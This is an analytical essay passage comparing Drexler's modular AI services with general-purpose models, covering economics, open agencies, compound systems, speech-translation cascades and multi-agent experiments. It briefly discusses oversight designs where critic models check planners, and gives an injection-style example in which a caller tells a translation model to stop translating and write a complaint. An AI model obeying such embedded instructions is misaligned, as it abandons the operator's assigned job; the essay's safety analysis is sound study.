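In *The Modularity of Mind*, Fodor argued that evidence for a belief can come from anything a person knows. Someone wondering whether a neighbour is at home might notice that her car is missing, then remember that she sold it last week, that today is a public holiday and that her team is playing on television. A module for beliefs about neighbours would need access to facts about cars, holidays and football, and the list has no obvious end. Fodor also held that people judge a belief partly by how well it fits everything else they believe. A general-purpose system seems better suited to this than a collection of modules,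 because it can learn about all these subjects and relate them.

Fodor did not draw that conclusion. If central thought really has to consult everything, a single general-purpose program would face the same difficulty as a set of modules. Even 1,000 beliefs form 499,500 pairs and more than 166 million groups of three, so a mind that checked every combination would take far too long to decide anything. In *On Fodor's Problem*, Peter Carruthers replies that computations probably have to be modular to be tractable. In *Moderately Massive Modularity*, he suggests that a language module combines what the mind's other specialised modules produce.

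Another possible reply is that people's beliefs are less unified than Fodor thought. *Too little and too latent* (1985), a commentary on his book, remarks that Fodor credits his belief system with an integrity that the commentator can't find in his own. For example, someone may know that the neighbour sold her car and still conclude from the empty drive that she is out.

However, a general system can learn to guess which facts are relevant, as people presumably do, and accept some mistakes rather than check every combination. Large language models use a mechanism called attention, which weights parts of the input differently and so lets a model connect a remark on the first page of a document with one on the last. This weakens the claim that only modules are tractable. Separate services could make similar connections by searching one shared store of knowledge, but they would then no longer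 be encapsulated, and the interface would have to handle almost any kind of information.

### Tasks without obvious parts

Ngo's central objection to Drexler is that many complex tasks don't split into separable subtasks. His example is the post he was writing. Most of the time, he had to keep in mind an overall impression of Drexler's ideas, which came from conversations and essays, drew on a wide range of background knowledge, and changed frequently as he wrote. Ngo can't see how several services could share the work of understanding such an idea, or how one service that did all the understanding could work with another that wrote the essay. The first could pass on a summary, but a writer often discovers what is wrong with a summary only when trying to write the next paragraph.

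Drexler commented on early drafts of the post, and Ngo changed his account of the proposal in response. Ngo also thanks three other people for feedback. So the work was split between drafting and criticism, with drafts and comments as the interface. But each critic had to understand the whole proposal to be of much use. These were people with general ability, so their division of labour is not good evidence that narrow services could split the work in the same way.

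Ngo accepts modules but objects to requiring that people specify, or even understand, what each module does and what passes between them. He argues that people aren't clever enough to work out the best internal structure for a mind, so a system that learns its own structure should do better. Drexler, by contrast, requires every service to have a known task. Ngo points out that without this requirement, each lobe of the human brain would count as a service, and a collection of services could be unsafe in all the usual ways.

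The disagreement is therefore partly about how much understandable interfaces would slow the work. In *How Lumpy AI Services?*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson quotes another reader of Drexler, Peter McCluskey, on the search for a cure for cancer. McCluskey thought that dividing the search into narrower goals, and having people check that each was acceptable, might delay the cure by hours or months compared with using a single agent for everything. A few hours' delay would be worth accepting for the chance to catch a bad plan, but months would be much harder to defend to patients. McCluskey could not think of a realistic case where delay would create a strong incentive to use the single agent, but he found this one uncomfortably close.

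Even if people can divide the tasks, Ngo expects the resulting services to overlap, because humans use many of the same faculties for most tasks. A legal service and a medical service would both have to read closely, follow a long history and notice contradictions. Training one system in these skills should be more efficient than training two. If that system could also pick up new tasks as quickly as people do, nobody would have to keep retraining it.

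A collection of services also needs a system to choose and combine them for each new task. Ngo thinks this system would need a broad understanding of the world and the ability to carry out long plans, so it raises the same doubt as Drexler's service for developing other services. More capable services would be easier to combine, but Ngo warns that each would also be harder to keep safe.

### What buyers pay for

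The economic argument begins with the cost of having many systems. Let *s* be the cost of specifying and training a specialised system for one task, and *j* the cost of joining it to the others and maintaining it. A general system costs *G* to build and *a* to adapt to each task. If *a* is less than *s* + *j*, the general system is cheaper once the number of tasks, *n*, is large enough:

*n* > *G* / (*s* + *j* − *a*).

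If *G* is $100 million, *s* + *j* is $300,000 and *a* is $50,000 (all invented figures), the general system is cheaper for more than 400 tasks. Few companies have that many tasks, but a developer can sell one general system to thousands of companies and spread the cost among them. A general system is also useful for unforeseen tasks, because nobody can order specialists for those in advance. The saving disappears if adapting the general system to a new task, and checking that it does the task well, costs as much as building a specialist.

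Buyers also want systems that act, as Gwern Branwen argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. A *tool AI* supplies information for a person to act on, while an *agent AI* acts by itself. A navigation program is a tool AI, but its users want to reach their destination, so Branwen expects them to prefer a car that drives them there. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a web page that accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, likewise says that AI companies work on agents because it makes business sense and users want them.

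A person who must approve each action also limits the speed of the whole process. By Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, making a fraction *p* of the work *k* times faster makes the whole process 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*k*) times faster. If a human check takes half the time of each decision in high-frequency trading, *p* is 0.5, and even infinitely fast software can only double the speed. Human checks can also make the results worse. Branwen describes "advanced chess", in which people play with the help of chess programs. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves themselves. By around 2007, human mistakes increasingly decided games, some as trivial as clicking the wrong square.

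According to Branwen, agents also learn better, because they can choose what to learn from. Suppose a system has to find, to within a kilogram, the load between 0 and 1 tonne at which a beam breaks. Testing random loads would take on the order of 1,000 attempts, while always testing the middle of the remaining range takes about 10, because each test halves the range. AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, reached professional level by learning to predict human moves, and then became superhuman by playing against itself.

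These are good arguments for autonomy, but a system can be autonomous and narrow. A trading program that buys and sells without approval does only one job, while a chatbot that answers questions on any subject may take no action. An autonomous system needs generality when its job raises problems that its builders did not foresee. An agent that books trips, for instance, may have to interpret a visa rule or dispute a charge. Branwen comes closer to arguing for generality when imagining a company whose central network designs a new network for each customer, using what it has learned from thousands of earlier jobs. But the networks it designs could still be specialists, much like the products of Drexler's development services.

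Hanson doubts that efficiency will favour one large system. He calls a service *lumpy* if it covers a wide set of tasks and would be much less efficient in smaller pieces. In his view, people who expect very large lumps in AI resemble Marx and Engels, who expected a few giant firms to take over the economy. Economists have since found that a firm tends to do better making something than buying it when the work needs tight coordination with the firm's core decisions, or when a useful contract with an outside supplier is hard to write. Otherwise smaller firms tend to be more efficient. Hanson adds that beginners overestimate how easy it is to build large software systems without much structure, and that even the best machine-learning systems have a lot of structure.

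Hanson's test for firms works fairly well for AI tasks. Payroll needs little from the rest of a business and is easy to specify, so a separate service makes sense. Writing Ngo's post needed constant coordination, and nobody could have written a contract to outsource half of it. But the size of a firm doesn't determine the range of the AI systems it uses, since one company could own a thousand narrow services or rent the same general model as a thousand others. A growing firm also has to manage more people, whereas a developer can copy a trained model cheaply and use the copies for unrelated tasks. The history of firms therefore gives little reason to expect AI systems to stay narrow, even if it suggests that large ones will have a lot of internal structure.

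Hanson also lists pressures towards large technology firms that are unrelated to how well their products work. Complying with regulation has fixed costs that are harder for small firms to bear, and governments tax exchanges between firms but not within them. Such pressures could help the developer of a general system even where specialized systems from separate suppliers would do the job better.

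## The view that the two differ only in degree

People who think the two approaches differ only in degree treat mixtures of them as the normal case. General models now serve as components of larger systems, and many systems with a wide range of abilities are built from components. Supporters of each approach also accept some mixing. Goldfeder and colleagues argue for specialists but allow for a general-purpose product that specialises internally. Ngo expects single general systems to win but accepts that they may contain modules.

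Being made of parts and having a wide range of abilities are separate properties. A doctor with broad training who spends every Tuesday giving flu vaccinations is one part of the clinic's process that day, but she keeps all her other skills. The claim that modular and general-purpose AI differ only in degree therefore covers two scales, and on this view neither has a natural break.

Separateness comes in degrees. *Beyond Monolithic Models* (Schuler, Scotti and Mirandola, 2026) compares three designs for an office assistant that drafts requests and starts approval procedures. In the first, one model absorbs the approval rules in training, so a new rule means retraining the model and testing everything again. In the second, engineers divide the work into steps but write the rules into the instructions for each step, so they have to find and edit every instruction that a new rule affects. Schuler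 and colleagues prefer the third, which puts an explicit, versioned set of rules at each boundary between steps, so that engineers can change a rule there and retest only the neighbouring parts. The comparison shows that a system can have many parts that are still hard to change one at a time, but it is a worked scenario and not an experiment, so it doesn't show how much effort the preferred design would save.

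### Drexler after four years of language models

OpenAI published its paper on the language model GPT-2 a month after Drexler's 2019 report. When Drexler reviewed the report four years later, he thought its abstract picture of how people develop and organise AI still fitted well, though he had not anticipated anything like language models.

He still held that general ability can come from a flexible system of services, and that AI can speed up its own development without any system rewriting itself. For the second claim, he could now point to developers who used language models to produce training data for other language models. He still knew of no persuasive argument that one powerful agent would be more valuable than an organised group of task-focused ones.

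Drexler changed his view of what a service contains. He had expected specialised systems to provide specialised services, but a single language model could translate, summarise, answer medical questions and write code. Developers could fit it to one job with extra training or just with instructions. He concluded that generality makes specialisation easier. He had earlier pictured services as tiles covering a space of tasks, and one model could now lie under many of those tiles.

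*Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, is more critical. Its author agrees with much of the report but thinks it neglected *foundation models*, which developers train on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. The author got the impression from the report that developers would train a new model from scratch for each task in the economy, but allows that Drexler may not have meant this. This affects the case for building part by part, because services that share a foundation model don't each have to be trained separately on the knowledge they have in common.

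Drexler also conceded some points to supporters of general systems. In 2019 he had argued that a general agent would be more complex to build than a set of services, because it would have to combine many different functions in one system. He now thought language models had weakened this argument significantly, though not decisively. He also thought general agents might be easier to develop than he had supposed, and that people would probably build them even if they added little to what services could do.

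One participant in the online discussion of the 2019 report had anticipated part of this revision, suggesting that generality and the pursuit of goals are separate properties. If so, a developer could replace the algorithm inside every service with one general learning algorithm without making any service more of an agent. A translation service would still take in text and return text, even if the same algorithm also planned bus routes for another service. The person who replied mostly agreed, but predicted that once such an algorithm existed, someone would use it to build a general agent for the economic benefits that services had not yet provided. They could both be right, because people could build an agent with the algorithm even if using it inside a service did not make that service more of an agent.

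### Open agencies

Drexler contrasts two ways of organising highly capable AI. A *unitary agent* has its own goals, makes plans that people may be unable to read, and carries them out itself. In an *open agency*, people give a goal to several models, which propose different plans. Other models criticise and compare the plans to help people choose one. Separate agents then carry it out in small steps, with schedules and budgets, while other systems monitor the results so that people can revise the plan.

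Drexler's everyday example is travel planning. Several models might propose itineraries, another might check connections and prices, and the traveller would pick an itinerary. A booking program would then make only the reservations in that itinerary. He thinks this arrangement suits projects such as building a factory or developing a drug, which need many skills over a long time. He accepts that a unitary agent may be efficient and cause no special problems for playing board games or driving, where decisions come quickly.

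An open agency consists of roles, and Drexler stresses that it does not specify which systems fill them. One large, general model could in principle fill every role, and the organisation would still be modular, although each part could do the work of any other. Drexler also uses this distinction between roles and systems to respond to Sutton's bitter lesson. In his view, the lesson concerns how to build and train models, and a model that can do every task may still work best with different instructions for each.

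The arrangement loses some of its value if the same model fills every role. Suppose a planning model makes a serious mistake in one plan out of ten, and a critic misses one such mistake in ten. If the two fail independently, one plan in a hundred gets through with a serious mistake. But if the critic is a copy of the planner with the same blind spots, it could miss all of those mistakes, and one plan in ten would get through with a serious mistake. Drexler would use different training and instructions to make the models differ. How far instructions alone can do this is an empirical question.

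Another objection is that the contrast between open agencies and unitary agents is too sharp. Any sensible designer of a unitary agent would make it write out its plans and probably have it check its own work in several stages. An open agency with one model in every role and a unitary agent with internal checks might then differ mainly in how much people can see and where they can intervene. That is a difference of degree, though it could be important to the people in charge.

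### Compound systems

Engineers use a broader term, *compound AI systems*. *Compound AI Systems Optimization* (Lee, Yi and colleagues, 2025) traces the term to a 2024 essay in which Matei Zaharia and others at Berkeley AI Research defined them as systems that handle AI tasks with multiple interacting components. The components can be several models, or one model with a search engine, a calculator or a store of documents. Compound systems contrast with a single statistical model, such as one that only predicts the next token.

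This definition covers both ATR's 1993 interpreting telephone and a modern chatbot with web search. *From Standalone LLMs to Integrated Intelligence* (2025) uses a narrower definition that requires a large language model, which would exclude ATR's system. The paper's definition also excludes a language model that developers have only trained further, without connecting it to anything else.

Drexler says in *Framework for a Hypercapable World* (AI Prospects) that compound systems have become dominant. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) provides the best available figures. It draws on interviews with 20 teams and a survey of people who build AI agents, and its main results cover 86 systems that were already in use or on trial. Of the 22 respondents who said how many models their system used, 59 per cent reported more than one. Half of the interviewed teams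 also combined models. Three cases paired chemistry models with general reasoning models, and another sent easy subtasks to smaller models to save money. Some teams kept an old model running beside a newer one because the newer one broke their existing instructions and tests.

The 59 per cent is a weak estimate. Even a random sample of 22 would be consistent with a true share from about 39 to 77 per cent, and this sample came largely through professional networks and events. Pan and colleagues warn against treating their figures as fixed estimates of prevalence. Zaharia also co-led the survey, so it isn't fully independent of the essay that popularised the term. But counting models understates how many systems are compound, because an agent with one model and several tools is also compound. Nearly every agent in the survey probably meets that definition. The study therefore supports Drexler's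 claim for agents, but it can't show how common compound systems are in AI as a whole.

### Four possible dividing lines

If modular and general-purpose systems differ in kind, some property should separate them cleanly. Four candidates are whether the system's tasks are fixed in advance, whether it can acquire new skills, who integrates its parts, and whether it sets its own subgoals.

Three systems make good test cases. Google's 2025 speech-to-speech model is specialised, since it only translates. GPT-Realtime-2 is a general model, but a developer could instruct it to do nothing except interpret phone calls. Pan and colleagues describe a compound system, one of several agents, that helps clinicians obtain approval from insurers. It always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary, then identifies risks. A language model scores how reliable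 the answers are, and doubtful ones go to human experts.

| | Google's translation model | GPT-Realtime-2 as an interpreter | Insurance agent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Who fixed the tasks?** | Google, through training | The developer, through an instruction | The developers, through a written workflow |
| **How does it gain a skill?** | Retraining | New instructions or examples, or retraining | Mostly changes by its developers |
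| **Who integrates the parts?** | Training | Training | The developers |
| **Does it set subgoals?** | No | Hardly | Within each step |

All three systems have a fixed range of permitted tasks, so the difference must lie in what they are able to do. Counting tasks doesn't settle this, because a model that translates between any two of 70 languages does one task, or 4,830 if each direction counts separately. A better test is whether someone can give the system a new kind of task by describing it. Users can choose a language for Google's model, but they can't ask it for a dinner menu. A developer can get one from GPT-Realtime-2 by changing a sentence in its instructions. This test separates the models fairly sharply by what people can ask them to do, but how well they do it is still a matter of degree.

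Whether a whole system counts as modular or general-purpose depends on who is allowed to write its instructions. The insurance agent's developers could probably rewrite them for a different kind of paperwork, but the clinicians who use it may not be able to.

François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills over a range of tasks, given its built-in knowledge, its experience and how far the new tasks differ from those it has met before. This definition, mentioned earlier as the closest to that of Goldfeder and colleagues, separates skill, the product of this process, from the ability to acquire it. A phrase book with a million sentences could be very useful to a traveller, but it never learns another one. Likewise, a collection of a thousand specialists might be highly skilled yet unable to learn anything new.

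On Chollet's measure, this apparent difference in kind is one of degree. *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence* (2022) defines the measure roughly as the speed of acquiring a skill divided by the experience, knowledge and built-in structure needed to acquire it, and concludes that general intelligence is a scale. The translation model is low on that scale because it needs retraining to gain a skill. GPT-Realtime-2 is higher if it can pick up a task from a few examples, although its parameters stay the same while it works.

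The result also depends on what counts as the learner. Drexler's collection of services includes systems that build new services on demand, so the collection can acquire a skill even if no finished service can. Similarly, the insurance agent learns little by itself, but it improves when its developers study the experts' corrections and revise it, so the agent and its developers together learn a good deal. The definition gives no reason to treat the developers as outside the system.

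Engineers joined ATR's programs by hand, while training joins the internal parts of a single model. Lee and colleagues help describe the many cases in between by treating a compound system as a graph whose nodes are components. A switch, *c*<sub>ij</sub>(τ), equals 1 if component *i* sends its output to component *j* when the system is in state τ, and 0 otherwise. The state includes the user's request and any results so far.

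Systems differ by degree in how much of the integration their developers do. Developers do all of it if they permanently fix which components every request passes through. They could instead write a rule that makes the route depend on the request, such as sending only expensive treatments to an extra reviewer. They could also let a language model choose the next component, or let software redesign the graph by adding and removing components. Of the 26 methods for improving compound systems that Lee and colleagues review, half keep the structure fixed and half can change it.

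A model can also take over integration that the surrounding system used to do, as GPT-Realtime-2 did when it replaced chains of separate voice tools. *AI System to Model Innovation*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggests that researchers who spread new compound-system techniques could provide early signs of what leading models will be able to do. If so, a system could change from compound to unitary with little change in what its users get.

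A critic of Drexler's plan still sees a difference in kind and, like Ngo, expects a collection of services either to need a general system somewhere inside it or to leave out what is central to intelligence. The objection has some force when one model chooses all the components and plans all the work. Drexler partly accepts this. AI Prospects' *Orchestrating Intelligence* describes coordinating models that direct specialised agents, and treats being a generalist as one more specialised role. But the objection depends on coordination being difficult, and the insurance agent's developers did not need a general system to put three steps in order.

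**Setting subgoals.** The insurance agent can choose how to complete each step, but its developers chose the steps. Most of the agents that Pan and colleagues surveyed have similarly little freedom. Only one of the 20 interviewed teams let its agent explore without a set workflow, and only in an isolated environment with strict automatic checks. About 68 per cent of the surveyed agents take at most ten steps before a person intervenes, and 47 per cent take fewer than five. These limits differ only in degree from a limit of fifty steps.

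It is also unclear what counts as a subgoal. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* of Drexler's report points out that people constantly decide what to look at, which book to read or which part of a problem to try first, and asks whether AI can keep solving hard problems without making such choices. Whether a system sets subgoals doesn't show how wide its range is. A chess program already decides which moves to examine more deeply, so if that counts, a very narrow system can set subgoals. A model that answers questions on any subject may never choose what to work on, and Chollet's definition doesn't require it to, as *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) notes in its criticism of the definition.

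The only fairly sharp line, then, is between models that can take on a task from a description and models that can't. The claim that modular and general-purpose AI differ only in degree is more accurate for whole systems than for the models inside them. Even where there is no sharp line, the difference can be large. Google's translation model and GPT-Realtime-2 differ greatly in how many kinds of task they can do, and knowing that intermediate models exist doesn't help someone choose between them.

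### The job and the model behind it

Suppose a telephone company could use either of those models to translate calls. On an ordinary call, both would take in speech in one language and return it in another. Judged by that job, both systems are specialised, but judged by what the underlying model can do, only Google's is, because GPT-Realtime-2 can still do everything it could do before the developer gave it an instruction.

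The company's purchasing manager and security manager agree about the facts but want to predict different things. The purchasing manager wants to know how accurate the translations will be and what they will cost, so the job is the right thing to look at. The security manager wants to know what happens when a caller says, "Stop translating and help me write a complaint." Google's model has no way to treat this as a request, so it should translate the sentence. GPT-Realtime-2 might translate it or start writing the complaint. A test on 1,000 ordinary calls could give both models the same score and never show this difference.

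Such cases are common among the agents that Pan and colleagues studied in detail. Of the 20 teams, 16 used structured workflows and 14 used off-the-shelf models without further training, so at least ten did both. The models were mostly leading commercial ones, such as Claude and OpenAI's o3, so many of these systems would count as specialised in the job they do even though they run on a general-purpose model.

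## Can thinking be divided at clean interfaces?

Building AI part by part is easiest when little information has to pass between the parts. Drexler expects most tasks, even invention, to divide into parts like this, whereas Ngo thinks many complex tasks do not. People who see only a difference of degree between modular and general systems expect that whether a task divides well will depend on the task and on how much information the interface can carry.

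An interface is *clean* if the next component would gain nothing from seeing what came before it. Let *X* be the original input, *M* the message that crosses the interface and *Y* the correct final output. The interface is clean when

P(*Y* | *M*, *X*) = P(*Y* | *M*),

so that anyone who has the message can ignore the original. Hardly any real interface meets this condition exactly. Near-decomposability requires only weak ties between parts, so what matters in practice is how much the missing information is worth.

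### What a transcript leaves out

Engineers call a speech translation system a *cascade* if, like ATR's, it transcribes the words and then translates the text. A *direct* model translates speech without a transcript. Transcripts usually omit tone, stress and hesitation, which can change the meaning. Depending on where the speaker pauses, "John laughed at the party" can mean that he laughed while he was there or that he ridiculed a political party. The two meanings require different sentences in German.

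*Speech is More Than Words* (2024) describes a test built from such pairs. Let *X*<sub>1</sub> and *X*<sub>2</sub> be two recordings of the same words, *Y*<sub>1</sub> and *Y*<sub>2</sub> their correct translations, and *f*(*Y* | *X*) a system's score for how well a translation fits a recording. To pass the strict version of the test, a system needs

*f*(*Y*<sub>1</sub> | *X*<sub>1</sub>) > *f*(*Y*<sub>2</sub> | *X*<sub>1</sub>) and *f*(*Y*<sub>2</sub> | *X*<sub>2</sub>) > *f*(*Y*<sub>1</sub> | *X*<sub>2</sub>).

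If the speech recogniser produces the same transcript for both recordings, the translator would have to rank *Y*<sub>1</sub> above *Y*<sub>2</sub> and *Y*<sub>2</sub> above *Y*<sub>1</sub> on identical input, which no translator can do. Direct models did outperform cascades on this test, although their translations often did not reflect prosody (stress, rhythm and intonation) that the models had represented internally. Some cascades also captured a little prosody when the two transcripts differed in a surface detail, even one as small as a comma.

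The test shows that the loss can happen but gives little evidence of how often it does, because a language model wrote the sentences to be ambiguous and a speech program read them aloud. On ordinary measures of translation quality, the same cascades did better than the direct models.

*Hearing to Translate* (Papi, Garcia Gilabert and colleagues, 2025) is a much broader comparison of 22 systems on 16 benchmarks, covering 13 language pairs and difficulties such as accents, noise and stuttering. Twelve systems were cascades, four were direct translation models, and six were *speech language models*, in which a sound encoder feeds a large language model lists of numbers instead of a transcript. All the models had fewer than 32 billion parameters, so the results may not hold for the largest commercial ones.

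Cascades were the most reliable overall, but the best speech language models sometimes matched or beat them. On a standard set of recordings translated into English, the best speech language model scored 93.5 and the best cascade 92.8. Human judges would confirm a 2-point gap on this scale about 90 per cent of the time, so 0.7 points is a small difference. In a human evaluation with 60 items for each of eight language pairs, the chosen cascade averaged 81.7 out of 100, the speech language model 80.4 and the direct model 78.3. Most of the direct model's deficit came from English to Chinese, where it scored 54.9. Without that pair, the three averages are within one point of each other.

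Some of the most useful evidence comes from swapping components. Papi and colleagues paired each of four speech recognisers with each of three language models and tested how accurately each pair handled the gender of people in a sentence. The table gives the percentage by which accuracy was lower for women than for men. A negative number means it was higher for women.

| Speech recogniser | With Aya | With Gemma 3 | With Tower+ |
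| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Whisper** | 17.8 | 26.1 | −3.9 |
| **Seamless** | 19.0 | 26.5 | −3.1 |
| **Canary** | 17.7 | 25.7 | −4.0 |
| **OWSM** | 18.9 | 25.2 | −4.2 |

Changing the recogniser moves the result by little more than a point, compared with about 30 points for the language model. The two components are very nearly independent for this property, and an engineer who wants to reduce the bias knows to replace the language model.

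Recognition errors, however, can sharply lower a cascade's score. On clips of 30 to 50 seconds taken from YouTube videos, the cascade of Whisper and Aya scored 66.2. Replacing Whisper with Seamless lowered the score to 36.6, and using either of the other language models with Seamless did not raise it above 37. Background noise had a similar effect. The recognisers often invented words, and the language models, which had no access to the sound, repeated the inventions or made them worse. Five of the six speech language models were at least as robust to noise as the cascades.

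On emotional speech, by contrast, cascades held up better than nearly all the others. The two studies measured different things, so this need not conflict with the result on prosody. A translation can be accurate and fluent and still miss the speaker's sarcasm. *Speech is More Than Words* points out that general quality scores, of the kind Papi and colleagues used, are insensitive to such differences.

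More recent comparisons also disagree. *NaijaS2ST* (2026) reports that the best end-to-end and speech language models beat a cascade on Nigerian languages with little training data, and it links the result to transcription errors that carry through to the translation. In *Benchmarking Speech-to-Speech Translation Models* (2026), a speech language model scored 0.880 for translation into English, against 0.861 and 0.852 for two cascades. Its speech also sounded much more natural, though this may be due more to the cascades' speech synthesisers than to their use of a transcript. But cascades won the 2025 round of a research competition in spoken translation. *MLLP-VRAIN UPV system for the IWSLT 2026 Simultaneous Speech Translation task* (2026) reports that a team in the next round chose a cascade partly for that reason and partly because it could pick each component freely. The team also hoped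 to learn which components would be best for building a speech language model later.

Text therefore works well as an interface for translating clear speech in well-resourced languages, but not when the recogniser is likely to be wrong. Engineers can sometimes repair an interface by sending more information through it, as ATR did with its list of candidate sentences. *Against the Monolithic Wireless World Model* (Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) points out that in mobile networks, a measurement of a radio channel can look good under one antenna and frequency setting and mean nothing under another. It argues for specialised components, with the settings attached to every request. The paper reports no experiment, but it identifies a common cause of bad interfaces, which is that the designers of the old component knew the context and never had to write it down.

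### Modules that train together

In a conventional self-driving system, one module detects other road users, another predicts where they will go and a third plans a route. Engineers train each module on its own target, which may penalize the detector as much for missing a parked car behind a fence as for missing a cyclist ahead, although only the cyclist affects the plan. Driving researchers have tried to keep the modules while letting training decide what passes between them.

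Hu, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Planning-oriented Autonomous Driving*, presented a system called UniAD that has separate modules for tracking, mapping, predicting motion, predicting which space will be occupied, and planning. The modules pass on lists of numbers instead of a finished list of objects. In the last stage of training, engineers minimise the sum of all five errors:

*L* = *L*<sub>track</sub> + *L*<sub>map</sub> + *L*<sub>motion</sub> + *L*<sub>occupancy</sub> + *L*<sub>plan</sub>.

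Because the modules are connected, an error in the plan also adjusts the tracker. Each module keeps its own error term, so an engineer can still read its predictions. On recorded drives, the planned path was on average 1.03 metres from the human driver's path, compared with 2.11 metres for an earlier camera-based system.

That test was weaker than it looked, because Zhai and colleagues showed in 2023 that a small network could do about as well without camera images, using only the car's own recent motion and a rough command such as "turn left". Many recorded drives are so simple that continuing as before is a good plan. A better test lets the system drive in a simulator, where its mistakes affect what happens next. *DriveTransformer* (Jia, You and colleagues, 2025) reports that its system completed about 35 per cent of simulated routes successfully, compared with about 16 per cent for UniAD.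 DriveTransformer keeps the separate tasks but drops the fixed order from perception to prediction to planning, so every task can exchange information with every other at each stage.

This progression favours Ngo's view that people should not have to specify what passes between modules. Both systems still use modules, so it does not show that modules are useless. But joint training can make a part harder to replace later. If the planner has learned to rely on how one tracker behaves, a better tracker could make the plans worse.

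### Splitting a problem among people

Perception and speech have stages that engineers can name in advance. Reasoning is harder to divide. The research organisation Ought studied whether it can be divided, and called the idea *factored cognition*. Its experiments tested whether a group can solve a hard problem when each person sees only a small piece of it.

In *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (Ought, 2020), the researchers wrote short, structured arguments for claims about film reviews. Each participant judged a single step without seeing the review or the rest of the argument. An argument for a false claim must contain a bad step, so the group should be able to reject it even though nobody reads all of it. This worked for some arguments, but participants often disagreed about whether a step was valid, which made the method unreliable even for arguments of only a few steps. Disagreement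 matters more as arguments get longer, since every extra step is another chance to reject a good argument.

Ought later tried language models in place of people. *Iterated Decomposition* (Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues, 2023) describes a process in which developers inspect the intermediate steps of a model's answer, find the step that failed, and divide or rewrite it. On questions about the placebo in a medical trial, this gave 65 per cent accuracy, compared with 25 per cent for a method that divided the task less. On whether participants had kept to their treatment, accuracy was 70 per cent, compared with 53.

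These are large gains, but people found the divisions by studying failures on one kind of task (reading research papers), and the arguments in the earlier experiment were written to have steps. Neither study shows that a group could divide a problem like writing Ngo's essay, where the writer doesn't know what the steps are until much of the thinking is done.

### Splitting a problem among agents

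Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tested division on a larger scale by comparing a single AI agent with four kinds of team. In an *independent* team, agents work alone and a program joins their answers without checking them. In a *centralised* team, a coordinator assigns and reviews the work. In a *decentralised* team, agents debate with one another. A *hybrid* team has a coordinator and some direct discussion between agents.

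The experiment covered six sets of tasks and nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, which gave 260 combinations after one model became unavailable for two of the sets. Every arrangement had the same instructions, tools and overall computing budget. Equal budgets matter because a team that does more computation might win for that reason alone. They also mean that any computation used for messages is unavailable for the task.

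| Task | Success rate of a single agent | Change with a team |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Financial analysis** | 34.9% | +57% to +81% |
| **Web research** | 31.8% | −35% to +9% |
| **Office tasks** | 62.9% | −11% to +6% |
| **Command-line tasks** | 34.4% | −19% to +2% |
| **Software repair** | 52.2% | −15% to −2% |
| **Planning in Minecraft** | 56.8% | −70% to −39% |

The percentage changes are relative to the single agent's success rate, so the best team on financial analysis succeeded 63.1 per cent of the time. On average, teams did 0.3 per cent worse than single agents, but the results varied widely.

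Financial analysis divides well among agents. To assess a merger, one agent can read regulatory news, another can study company filings and a third can look at the effect on operations. None needs to know what the others found until a coordinator combines their reports. A single agent has to do the same work in sequence and tends to search each source less thoroughly.

The planning tasks require a player in the game Minecraft to make an object from other materials. A single agent made a stone wall in three steps, by looking up the recipe, moving the stone into place and making the wall. A centralised team assigned one agent to look up the recipe, another to check the materials and a third to make the wall. The recipe lookup was instantaneous and every agent could already see the materials, so two of the three jobs were redundant, and the messages about them used much of the budget.

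Kim and colleagues gave each set of tasks a complexity score between 0 and 1. Financial analysis (0.41) and planning (0.42) scored almost the same, so difficulty alone doesn't explain the contrast between them. They conclude that dependence between steps matters more. The example also suggests a less general explanation, that the planning team divided the work badly. A coordinator that recognised a three-step job could have given all of it to one agent. The losses therefore show that dividing a task that should stay together makes results worse, but they don't show whether a coordinator could learn to recognise such tasks.

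Kim and colleagues also found that teams tend to stop helping once a single agent succeeds more than about 45 per cent of the time. If this holds, better models will make division less useful on any given task, which would support those who expect general systems to win. But six sets of tasks are few for such a rule, and they contain exceptions. Decentralised teams did better than a single agent on office tasks, where the single agent already succeeded 63 per cent of the time. On command-line tasks, where it succeeded only 34 per cent of the time, a coordinator made results 19 per cent worse. The software and command-line results come from only 20 problems for each combination.

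Their formula for choosing an arrangement picked the best one for 87 per cent of combinations that were not used to develop it, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. Predicting how well a system would perform was harder. The formula explained about 37 per cent of the variation in success. A much simpler one, based on the model's ability, the number of tools and the number of agents, explained 36 per cent, so detailed measurements of how the agents communicated added little.

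The amount of processing required can also limit how far work is divided, even when the work splits easily. In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), the amount of text each agent processed while building web applications was lowest with about eight agents. Beyond that, coordination added more text per agent than dividing the work removed. The total across all agents kept rising as the team grew, even while the amount per agent was falling.

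All of these experiments used teams of general-purpose models, so they test whether work can be divided but don't directly test whether narrow systems could do the divided jobs. Even an analyst who reads only company filings has to understand a great deal about business.

### Do trained models divide themselves?

Designers may not need to find the divisions if training produces them, and the brain gives some reason to expect that it will. *Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (Mahowald, Ivanova and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes *formal competence*, knowing the rules and patterns of a language, from *functional competence*, using language to do things in the world. In people, the two rely on different brain systems. Some patients with severe damage to their language areas can no longer produce or understand sentences but can still do arithmetic or play chess.

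Mahowald and colleagues argued that language models had largely mastered formal competence, but that their functional competence was patchy and often depended on extra training or outside tools. They inferred that a model that uses language as people do may need separate mechanisms for the two, either built in or learned in training. Their evidence predates the reasoning models of the past two years, so their claim about patchy competence no longer describes the best systems. The distinction still holds, because a model could become good at both without using the same parts for both.

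In *The LLM Language Network* (2024), AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues later looked for such parts directly. They used a method from brain imaging to search for units in language models that respond more to sentences than to strings of meaningless words. Switching off a small share of these units made performance on language tests collapse, whereas switching off the same number of random units did far less damage. They also looked for units specialised in reasoning and in understanding other people, but found them in only some models. Language models thus seem to contain something like a language system, but the evidence for a separate system for thought is weaker.

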